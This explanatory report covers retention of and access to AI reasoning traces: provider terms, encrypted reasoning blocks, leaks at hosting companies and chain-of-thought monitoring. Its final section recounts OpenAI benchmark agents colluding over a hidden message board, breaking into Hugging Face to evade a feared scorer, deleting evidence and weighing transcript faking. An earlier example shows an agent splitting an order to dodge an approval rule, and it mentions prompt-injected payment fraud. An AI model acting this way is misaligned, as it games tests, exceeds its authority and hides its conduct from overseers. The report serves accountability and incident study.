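# Who should be able to retrieve an AI system's reasoning record after the fact

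## What is an AI system's reasoning record, and who asks for it?

Many current AI models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. This text is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A reasoning record is the trace plus what a reader needs to interpret it: the prompts the model received, a log of its actions, and the model's version and settings. The record matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools (sending messages, editing files, making payments), often without a person approving each step. When an agent's action causes a loss, the trace may be the most direct evidence of why the agent took it. But the company that runs the model and sells access to it (the provider) usually withholds the trace, even from the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product (the deployer).

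### Why models write a trace

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it writes a reasoning trace, it first restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons what fails, then draws on all of this text for the answer. Without a trace, it has to start on its final answer at once, with no scratch work and no chance to change approach halfway, according to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models. Traces help most in mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools.

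Part of the explanation is architectural. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) therefore describes the trace as working memory that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through. The paper adds that models also tend to write out reasoning on tasks they could complete without it.

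That difference matters to anyone using a trace as evidence. A model has to write out some of the reasoning behind its result when a problem is hard, but does so only out of habit when the problem is easy, as approving a routine invoice probably is. The trace's faithfulness (the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the behaviour) is a separate matter. However, developers mostly reward the final result during training, not the trace, so a trace may contain things that training has removed from the answers, including, as Korbak and colleagues note, an intent to misbehave.

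Ronacher (2026) writes in *What Is Reasoning* that reasoning traces "really are just text". The model emits a special marker, and software routes whatever follows into a stream separate from the final answer. Reasoning can make up most of the output. In a sample response on OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models*, it accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, and on harder problems it can run to tens of thousands.

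### Trace, summary, answer and action log

Instead of the trace, users may see a shorter account of it, called a reasoning summary. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The visible answer is the text the model addresses to the user. The action log records the system's tool calls, commands and messages, with their results.

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A furniture maker asks its AI purchasing agent to buy 400 cardboard boxes before Friday. The company's handbook requires a manager's approval for any order above €650.

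| Artefact | Content |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Two quotes. Northgate is €612 but needs nine days, too late. Halden is €655 and delivers Thursday. Handbook: approval above €650. The manager is away until Monday. 390 boxes from Halden would be €638.63, so no approval needed. Order 390. |
| Reasoning summary | Compared two quotes for boxes and chose the supplier that could deliver in time. |
| Visible answer | I have ordered 390 boxes from Halden. They will arrive on Thursday. |
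| Action log | 10:41 `get_quotes(boxes, 400)`: 2 results. 10:41 `read_file(handbook)`: success. 10:42 `place_order(Halden, 390, €638.63)`: confirmed. |

Nothing in the summary or the answer is false. An attentive reader of the log could notice that the order is ten boxes short and €11.37 under the limit, and might guess the reason, but only the trace contains it.

Real traces are seldom this tidy. Ronacher finds those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, long and confusing. But some traces do contain frank statements. Korbak and colleagues give "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" as an example of what models write when hidden text on a web page has taken over their task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that intent often appears in an agent's reasoning before it appears in its actions.

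A trace can be useful even when the agent has done nothing devious. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a constructed case in which an employee asks a finance agent about a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent looks up the company's procedure, which prescribes the standard process for invoices under $50,000. A newer policy has cut that threshold to $25,000, but nobody has updated the procedure. All five of the agent's tool calls succeed, and one returns a flag that the vendor requires a procurement review. The agent ignores the flag because the procedure does not mention it. The payment goes out, and internal auditors object.

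An error monitor would find nothing wrong in that log. The log includes the outdated page among the other results, but the reasoning shows how the page led to the decision. Zhao and colleagues built software that works backward through such traces from the complaint, and in a test on 60 failures it located the faulty step in 72.7% of cases. They generated the failures themselves, and their method relies on reasoning that names its sources, so the rate on real traces could well be lower.

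Investigators need the rest of the record as well as the trace. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of an incident into system factors (training, standing instructions), contextual factors (a broken tool, a web page with hidden commands) and cognitive errors (the agent overlooks or misreads something). In their analysis, user prompts and outside material help identify only contextual factors, while traces and the record of responses and actions help identify all three kinds of cause. The version and settings mainly let investigators rerun the incident. The paper's term "activity log" covers prompts, traces and actions together, so it is broader than "action log".

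### Retaining, retrieving and disclosing

A company may have three different duties regarding a reasoning record, and people often confuse them. Retaining the record means storing it and not deleting it. Being able to retrieve it means being able to find the right record and produce it in a form a person can read. Disclosing it means giving it to someone else.

Saving an AI system's logs does not guarantee that the user can retrieve its reasoning. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves each session to the user's own disk. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his saved sessions to inspect the reasoning and finding a 600-character encrypted signature and no text. Anthropic holds the decryption key. McCanna had kept everything the software gave him, so he would have fully complied with a rule that only required him to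 keep logs.

Retrieval can also fail because the person asking can't say which record to look for. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out that someone with a complaint may have no identifier for the action in question. They also describe a failure of disclosure, in which an operator has a complete technical trace but the person affected by the action has received no notice and has no way to get a correction.

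A deployer can also meet a duty to disclose its records without making them readable. It could give an opponent in a lawsuit everything it has, in encrypted files that neither side can read. And an order to disclose cannot recover a record that the company has already deleted.

Proposals for agent logging differ in how much of this they cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans the agent rejected, and for an agent's decisions to remain reconstructible "by authorised parties". This requires access as well as retention, because those parties can't reconstruct a decision from a file they can't read. Someone must still authorise them. Ezell and colleagues distinguish a redacted log that goes into the incident report from a fuller one that the company keeps and shares with investigators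 on request.

### A fraudulent invoice

Suppose the furniture maker's agent also pays bills. An invoice arrives in the name of the company's regular timber supplier, but the bank account on it belongs to a fraudster. The agent pays the invoice, and the company discovers the loss forty-five days later, when the real supplier asks where its money is.

The case is invented but plausible. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models each run a simulated online retail business for a year, five times, in a market where about a quarter of the suppliers were fraudulent. Every model spent some of its purchasing budget with fraudulent suppliers, from 0.12% to 20.11%. These shares are based on a few orders and vary widely between runs, and most of the money went on defective or short deliveries, not forged invoices. The simulation is still relevant because no message told the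 agent which supplier had sent a bad lot, so the loss just showed up in the balance. Outside simulation, the security firm Zscaler documented two campaigns in which hidden instructions on websites led agents to make unauthorised payments, according to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026).

Ordinary payment controls may not catch such a transfer. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that when a company gives one agent access to email, procurement and payments, decades of separate controls can end up resting on a single identity. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, treats improper agent payments as first-party fraud, in which the authorised party itself causes the loss. The agent uses the credential its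 owner issued to it, so an identity check finds nothing wrong.

The furniture maker's agent may have paid because it overlooked the changed account number, because the invoice contained hidden instructions, or because it correctly followed an outdated company rule. The list of tool calls could look the same in all three cases, and even finding hidden text in the invoice would not prove that the text caused the payment. The 45-day delay makes matters worse because it exceeds the 30-day default retention period that Ezell and colleagues reported for Anthropic in 2025. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for agent logs, warned that harms which surface late may require longer storage.

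### Who wants the record

Ten parties could have an interest in the furniture maker's loss, and they do not all want to know the same thing.

| Party | Who holds the role | What the party wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that runs the model behind the agent | Did the model malfunction, and could it do so for other customers? |
| Deployer | The furniture maker, which lost the money | Why did our agent pay, and who should bear the loss? |
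| User | The accounts clerk who gave the agent the task | Did my instruction cause this, and can I still undo any of it? |
| Person harmed | The timber supplier, still unpaid | What did the agent do in my name, and who will put it right? |
| Auditor | The furniture maker's outside accountants | Did the payment follow the approval rules, and who gave the agent its authority? |
| Regulator | The authority that supervises the provider | Is this one failure or a pattern? |
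| Police | The detectives on the fraud | Who sent the invoice, and did anyone inside help? |
| Court | The judge in any lawsuit over the loss | Which side's account of the cause does the evidence support? |
| Independent investigator | A specialist with no stake in the dispute | What chain of causes led to the payment, and what would prevent another? |
| Public | Other businesses and their customers | Is it safe to let such agents handle money? |

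Several of these questions can be answered with much less than the full record. Shi and DiFranzo argue that developers need the detailed course of events, while auditors need to know the permissions and which version of the policy was in force. An affected outsider may need only the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. A full trace may expose other people's data or proprietary reasoning, but a short summary may omit what the outsider needs to challenge the action. Shi and DiFranzo propose a separate view for each role, all tied to the same source record.

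Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 papers, manuals and other public documents on agent systems. They found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37, but a way for people to contest an action in only one. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and companies may have controls they don't publish, so the counts measure what outsiders can find out, not which controls exist.

Public authorities already make demands of this kind. California's attorney general has issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena over cybersecurity risks, including an incident in which its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Law360 reports in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Police and opponents in civil suits seek people's chatbot conversations, according to Washington Post reporting that Slashdot relayed in *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). A conversation consists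 of prompts and visible answers, so someone who obtains it does not necessarily obtain the trace.

The public has the most diffuse interest in reasoning records, and trade secrets are not the only reason to withhold them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, declines to recommend that companies publish traces. The concern is that outside pressure would lead developers to sanitise the reasoning and ruin it as evidence for everyone. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger but note that users who can read traces could report problems, and they make no recommendation either way. The objection to general publication has much less force against a single investigator who reads one trace in confidence after a loss.

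## Where is the record kept today, and who can read it?

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the raw reasoning trace from their customers and offer a summary instead. People who use ChatGPT in a browser get only the summary. A company whose software calls the model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) can also receive the trace in encrypted form. Google described a similar arrangement for its Gemini models in 2025, with a readable "thought summary" and an encrypted "thought signature" that the application sends back with its next request.

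Whether anyone can read that reasoning months later depends first on what the provider keeps.

### Default retention

OpenAI stores abuse monitoring logs and application state from its API. The logs help it catch customers who break its rules, and may contain prompts and responses. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or a third party from harm. Application state is the data a feature must retain to work. How long OpenAI keeps it depends on the endpoint, which is the API function that the customer's software calls. OpenAI stores response data from the Responses endpoint for at least 30 days, unless the customer turns storage off. It stores data from the agents and conversations endpoints until someone deletes it.

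This could decide the case of the furniture maker, which discovered its fraudulent payment after 45 days. OpenAI may have deleted both copies by then if the agent ran on the Responses endpoint, but the state would still be there if it ran on the agents endpoint. A programmer normally picks an endpoint for convenience, probably without thinking about a fraud investigation.

Even a surviving copy may not include the reasoning trace. OpenAI's terms cover prompts, responses and "customer content" but don't mention reasoning traces. There is reason to think the stored data includes them, since OpenAI counts reasoning among a model's output tokens, and a conversation that resumes from stored state has to get its earlier reasoning from somewhere. But a customer who retrieves a stored response would presumably get only what it received the first time.

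Anthropic's retention rules depend on the model. Its *Covered Models* lists six that the company judges to carry a higher risk of misuse because of their abilities: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, designated in June 2026, their 5.1 versions from August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from November 9. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and completions from these models for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Other Claude models stay under the customer's existing terms. It is unclear whether "completions" includes reasoning traces, as it is with "responses" at OpenAI.

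By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. If an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and an audit log of who viewed their data. These controls all restrict Anthropic's staff, but they don't let customers read their agents' reasoning.

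Anthropic may not hold the data. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays in Amazon's cloud, and when a customer uses Google Cloud's Agent Platform, it stays in Google's. But Amazon also sells access to Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data itself. An investigator would have to find out how the furniture maker bought its model before knowing which company to write to.

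Consumers have fewer choices. Anthropic already retained inputs and outputs on its Free, Pro and Max plans, so the 30-day rule did not change those plans. OpenAI's zero-retention option does not cover its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A provider is therefore more likely to have a consumer's conversation than a large bank's, although the consumer sees no more of the reasoning than the bank does.

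### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI requires prior approval for it, and Anthropic enables it one account at a time for qualified business accounts, according to its *Zero data retention*, which covers Claude Code. An ordinary furniture maker would probably be on default terms. The customers who push hardest for zero retention are in fields such as banking, healthcare and law, where someone is also especially likely to demand an explanation of a decision later.

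OpenAI also offers a weaker option than full zero retention, called Modified Abuse Monitoring. It keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but doesn't change how application state is stored, so a copy of the customer's data may still exist. Full zero retention also turns the storage setting off on the main endpoints, even if a request turns it on. The agents and conversations endpoints are not eligible for zero retention, so they may still store data for a customer that has it everywhere else.

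"Zero" retention has further exceptions. Anthropic may store Claude Code sessions where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Both companies also cache prompts to save computation. OpenAI may hold encrypted numerical data derived from a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours, and Anthropic temporarily stores hashed representations, from which nobody could read the prompt. Neither cache would help the furniture maker after 45 days. Outside services are more promising. If an agent searches the web or calls another company's tool, that company may still have what the agent sent, depending on its own retention policy.

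### One request, step by step

Suppose the furniture maker does have zero data retention. Its agent then handles the forged invoice as follows.

1. The company's software sends the provider the invoice, the agent's standing instructions and a list of tools that the agent may use.
2. The model writes its reasoning trace on the provider's servers. The trace exists there, briefly, as readable text.
3. The server encrypts the trace with a key that the provider holds. It returns the encrypted reasoning block along with the model's first tool call, a request to look up the supplier, and keeps no copy.
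4. The software looks up the supplier. It then sends back the whole conversation so far, including the encrypted block, because the provider has stored nothing from the first round. The server decrypts the block so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.
5. The model calls the payment tool, and the server returns a second encrypted block with the call. The software pays the fraudster and reports success, and the model writes a closing message to the accounts clerk. The provider discards the text.

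The encrypted block exists because of step 4. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains why in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). If a provider doesn't store the conversation, the customer's software has to carry the model's hidden state from one turn to the next. Encryption prevents the software from reading or changing that state.

Forty-five days later, the furniture maker has the prompts, the action log, the closing message and two blocks of ciphertext it can't decrypt. The provider has the key but no copy of the ciphertext. If an auditor asks for the agent's reasoning, both can truthfully say they are unable to produce it.

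The furniture maker may not have the blocks. Its software needs them only while the task is running, and a developer who regards them as clutter may well discard them afterwards. The company also cannot recover the reasoning by giving the same invoice to the same model again. The model would produce a new trace, which might not resemble the old one, and it might decide not to pay the invoice.

If the blocks do survive, the furniture maker could supply the ciphertext and the provider could decrypt it. This would be technically easy because the provider's servers already decrypt such blocks whenever an application returns them. But the retention terms of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no procedure for a customer to have a stored block decrypted, so the customer would depend on the provider's willingness to help. The terms also don't specify how long the keys will remain valid. A provider could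 replace its keys next month and destroy the old ones without breaching those terms, which would make every older block in its customers' archives permanently unreadable.

### One key for all customers

The best public evidence about these keys comes from tests that Green ran in May 2026 on the blocks that OpenAI and Anthropic return. He found that the servers reject a block if its encrypted content has been altered, and that blocks were not tied to the customer account that had produced them. He inferred that each provider was probably using a single global key for all its customers' reasoning and did not change it often.

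The provider probably uses a single key, but it could hold many and choose among them by a label in each block, which might look the same from outside. The tests were also a weekend project, so they can't establish how long a key lasts over months or years. OpenAI told Green that it could not reproduce his report. Anthropic answered that it saw no security implications, though it might add a warning to its documentation for developers. Researchers later showed that the hidden text could be exposed.

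If Green is right about the single key, the provider can't give the furniture maker the key to its two blocks, because the same key would open every other customer's blocks. It can't safely give the key to a court or a regulator either. It would have to decrypt the blocks itself and hand over the text, and everyone else would have to trust that the text was complete. If the key were stolen, all the blocks that customers have kept would be at risk. And a customer that wanted its blocks made permanently unreadable couldn't have the provider delete the key, as it could if each customer had a separate key.

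The tests showed that the servers reject altered blocks, so a successful decryption would be good evidence that the furniture maker had not edited its agent's reasoning. It would be much weaker evidence that the reasoning belonged to this payment rather than another task, because Green found nothing that ties a block to its session. To establish that link, an investigator would need other records, such as the furniture maker's own session files, but the furniture maker controls those files and has an interest in the outcome.

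Green recommends that providers improve their key management so that a block works only in the session and account it came from. That would make the blocks more secure and better as evidence, but the customer still could not read them without a key of its own or a share in one. Providers have reasons for secrecy; Green suspects that hidden reasoning may contain sensitive information the model would not otherwise give a user.

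OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management option lets customers encrypt the content OpenAI stores for them with keys from their own key-management systems. The option applies to application state, the copy on OpenAI's servers, but it is not described as covering the reasoning blocks that OpenAI sends out.

### The split of August 2026

Until mid-2026, large customers could expect zero retention on the best models from both companies. On June 9 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of that class, including from customers with zero-retention agreements. Its reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards, and each variation may look harmless. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic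 acknowledged that the rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI accepted Anthropic's premise that the most serious misuse may be spread over several conversations, but proposed to look for such patterns without keeping the conversations where its staff could read them. As an example of such misuse, its head of product policy described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

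In the zero-retention version, prompts and responses remain on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a problem, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but no content. The customer receives the full alert and can share more with OpenAI if it wants to appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. The automated systems must still read the content to judge it, so "customer-controlled" here has to mean that OpenAI's software can use the key for this purpose but its employees cannot.

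Anthropic changed course within weeks. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, designed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys and access policies. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's own staff for review. Anthropic does not charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage.

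The two companies' terms were therefore much closer by late November than in August. OpenAI lists zero retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage. Anthropic is introducing its safeguards in phases. In the meantime, it is offering eligible customers zero retention on the three Fable models, including the newest, for internal business applications. This offer is temporary and excludes the Mythos models, and Anthropic may withdraw it. For everyone else, the 30-day minimum still applies.

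OpenAI may also declare a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice. One alternative, Safety Retention, is for investigating or preventing severe risks, and lets OpenAI's staff read content that its classifiers flag. Under another, Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception suggests that someone can open the logs, so a court might be able to obtain some of their content. OpenAI does not specify there whose key would decrypt them.

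These systems might help a customer find out why its agent did something, though they weren't designed for that. A deployer that stores its own monitoring data can keep it for years, so a 30-day limit would not stop the furniture maker. How much the data would help depends largely on whether it includes the reasoning. OpenAI refers to prompts and responses, and Anthropic to "activity data". Stripe, a payments company quoted in Anthropic's announcement, expects to keep "conversation logs" in its own cloud environment, which sounds like prompts and answers. If readable traces were included, these systems would give customers text that both companies hide from them everywhere else. It seems more likely that the trace is missing or included only as another encrypted block.

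If the furniture maker's agent had harmed someone else, customer-controlled storage would have left the only lasting copy of the conversation with the company that had the most to lose from its disclosure. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, a party with different interests at least holds a second copy for that time.

### Do zero-retention promises hold?

A customer can't inspect a provider's servers to check the promise that nothing is left on them. The security company Dragos found a way to test part of that promise from outside, which its research chief, Moore, described in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), published on November 19. From July to November, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a web link and a set of working credentials, such as keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. No link or set of credentials appeared in more than one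 prompt, so any later use of one showed that someone or something had read that prompt, and which route the prompt had taken.

The team traced about 2,000 routes and found intruders stealing data from at least three companies that host models for others. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred keys, and the attackers began testing some of the keys within hours. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an account by the anoni.net community, reports that in the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag.

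These thefts do not prove that the hosts broke their promises, because a host has to read a prompt to answer it, and an intruder who is already inside can copy it then, whether or not the host stores it afterwards. Dragos also found that one Chinese AI lab's systems visited the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection, which is harder to excuse. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, published a notice about similar conduct on November 24. It said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention requests, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed, and reports no sign that prompts or responses reached third parties.

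Many of the weaknesses arose because a request can pass through several companies. OpenRouter, for example, accepts requests in one place and forwards them to a pool of hosts. Every company along the way can see the whole prompt and response, but the customer's privacy setting binds only the first. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) notes that one router was forwarding traffic to a marketplace it had not disclosed, and that several hundred routes ran through a system nobody could identify. McDaniel has an interest in alarming findings, as an employee of a company that sells tools to keep secrets out of prompts, but these findings come from Dragos's data.

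OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) confirms that the company removed three hosts and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests continually and will require assurances and validation before restoring any endpoint's status.

Dragos's method can detect when a host breaks a zero-retention promise, but it can't confirm that a host kept one, because a stored prompt that nobody opens leads to no link visits or key use. The published breaches involve hosting companies, not OpenAI's or Anthropic's own API, although *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* adds that large US providers also returned to visit links after a request. The study therefore doesn't show how often zero-retention promises fail, and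 it gives little reason to think that a forgotten copy will turn up when someone needs it. It does show that a zero-retention setting can leave the customer without a record while a thief has one.

A smaller finding was that a seller on one of the routes added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A deployer using that seller would have logged the prompt it sent, not the one the model received. If the added text had influenced the model, an investigator working from the deployer's files would not have found the cause there.

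### Open-weight models

A deployer can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The model outputs its trace as ordinary text, and the deployer's software can save the whole reasoning record. No provider encrypts the record, so the deployer doesn't need a key to read it.

Ollama and llama.cpp, two free, open-source programs for running such models, were both still receiving updates in late November. Ollama also has a cloud mode, which again sends the deployer's prompts to someone else's machines. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for the purpose costs $6,950. Dragos considers self-hosting sensible for most teams only when the work is especially sensitive. The furniture maker, which lost one invoice payment, might reasonably decide that the risk doesn't justify buying the machine.

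A deployer that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can usually still read the trace, but so can the host and any router in between, which are the kinds of companies that Dragos tested. A deployer that runs the model itself has the only copy of the record and could edit or delete the text without anyone noticing. If it altered an encrypted block, by contrast, the provider's server would reject it.

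The table compares these arrangements. Its entries for the default terms are based on the assumption that the "responses" or "completions" a provider retains include the trace, but the terms don't make this clear.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who holds the key | For how long | Who can read the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat account | Provider | Provider | Depends on the plan and the user's settings | Provider; the user sees a summary |
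| OpenAI API, default terms | OpenAI; the deployer may have encrypted blocks | OpenAI | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; at least 30 days, or until deletion, in application state | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, default terms | Anthropic or the cloud company; the deployer may have encrypted blocks | Anthropic for the blocks; eligible customers can add their own key to the retained copy | At least 30 days; longer for safety investigations or legal demands | At Anthropic, approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
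| Zero data retention | Deployer, as encrypted blocks | Provider | As long as the deployer keeps the blocks and the provider keeps the key | Neither party alone |
| Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | Deployer | Deployer for the monitoring data; provider for any encrypted blocks | Largely the deployer's choice | Unclear; the deployer can read prompts and answers |
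| Open-weight model at a hosting company | Deployer; possibly also the host and any routers | No key needed | The deployer's choice for its own copy; other copies depend on each company's practice | Deployer, host and any routers |
| Open-weight model on the deployer's own computers | Deployer | No key needed | The deployer's choice | Deployer |

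## What did outside investigators see after the Hugging Face attack?

Outsiders seldom get to read a provider's reasoning traces, but OpenAI made an exception in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. It let three researchers from other organisations read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the raw reasoning. Hugging Face had already investigated the attack without the reasoning, so we can compare what each investigation could find out.

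### The attack

In early July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents assigned those targets began looking for ways to cheat.

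The agents discovered they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, the internal repository they installed software from. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

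### What Hugging Face found without the reasoning

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, worked out a timeline and a list of compromised credentials, and separated real damage from decoys. The company first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence contained many attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers.

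The disclosure does not name the attacker, because Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was commercial or open-weight. The company could not have asked for the agents' reasoning because it didn't know whom to ask. It found out from OpenAI. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Until then, OpenAI had not known that its own agents were responsible.

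Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the summary, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face got some of this detail by luck. The agents had used a sandbox belonging to another company's customer as a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it while shutting down the attack. It could then match the agents' commands to the records on its own servers.

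The action log was very good, but Hugging Face still had to infer the motive. It believed the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. The evidence supported this, because the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the challenges and solutions of ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

METR, which had access to the agents' reasoning, reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so most of them had little need for an answer key. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents could have gotten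 a perfect score by submitting the flags they had generated.

Hugging Face was right that the agents were trying to cheat, but it could hardly have learned from its own servers about a mistaken belief formed at OpenAI. A company that relied on the action log alone might therefore respond by restricting access to the answer keys, which would do little to stop agents that already have the answers.

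The transcripts also contained decisions that led to no action. The investigators searched them for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One noticed exposed credentials and, in METR's paraphrase, decided that reporting them was not its task. Another recognised that the break-in was outside its work but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An action log would contain no record of the first agent's decision and would show only that the second agent continued.

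Other outsiders later learned a good deal without OpenAI's help. A group that included staff of the startup Parse and the research organisation Palisade Research wrote Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on September 25. The agents had stored fragments of their code behind almost a million shortened web links, which stayed public for more than two months. The group reassembled over 80,000 pieces of code from these fragments, and Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings.

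The recovered code shows attempts to delete evidence, and in one place an agent labels stolen credentials "LOOT". This is suggestive, but it is code the agents wrote to run, not a record of their deliberations. The discovery was largely accidental. Three of the authors began looking only after learning on September 11 that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their company's product.

### The terms of access

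People asked for the reasoning almost as soon as they knew OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes one demand to know how the system had rationalised its behaviour. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them.

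On July 29, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR, which evaluates AI models. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. The main terms were as follows.

- OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. This left out the message boards that agents had been using since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13.
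- The investigation covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.
- The investigators were not to assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.
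- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a high-level description of the scope and terms.
- The published report could quote at most thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. The private version for OpenAI had more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.
- The investigators could request data and question OpenAI's researchers, nine of whom they spoke to in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model behind most of the attack.

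The investigators therefore saw far more than their readers. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. The public has to trust the investigators' paraphrases, and even the investigators found some of the reasoning hard to interpret. The limit kept at least one piece of evidence from readers, a passage in which an agent expressed doubt about whether a method of faking its transcript would work. The passage was not among the thirty, and the investigators were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

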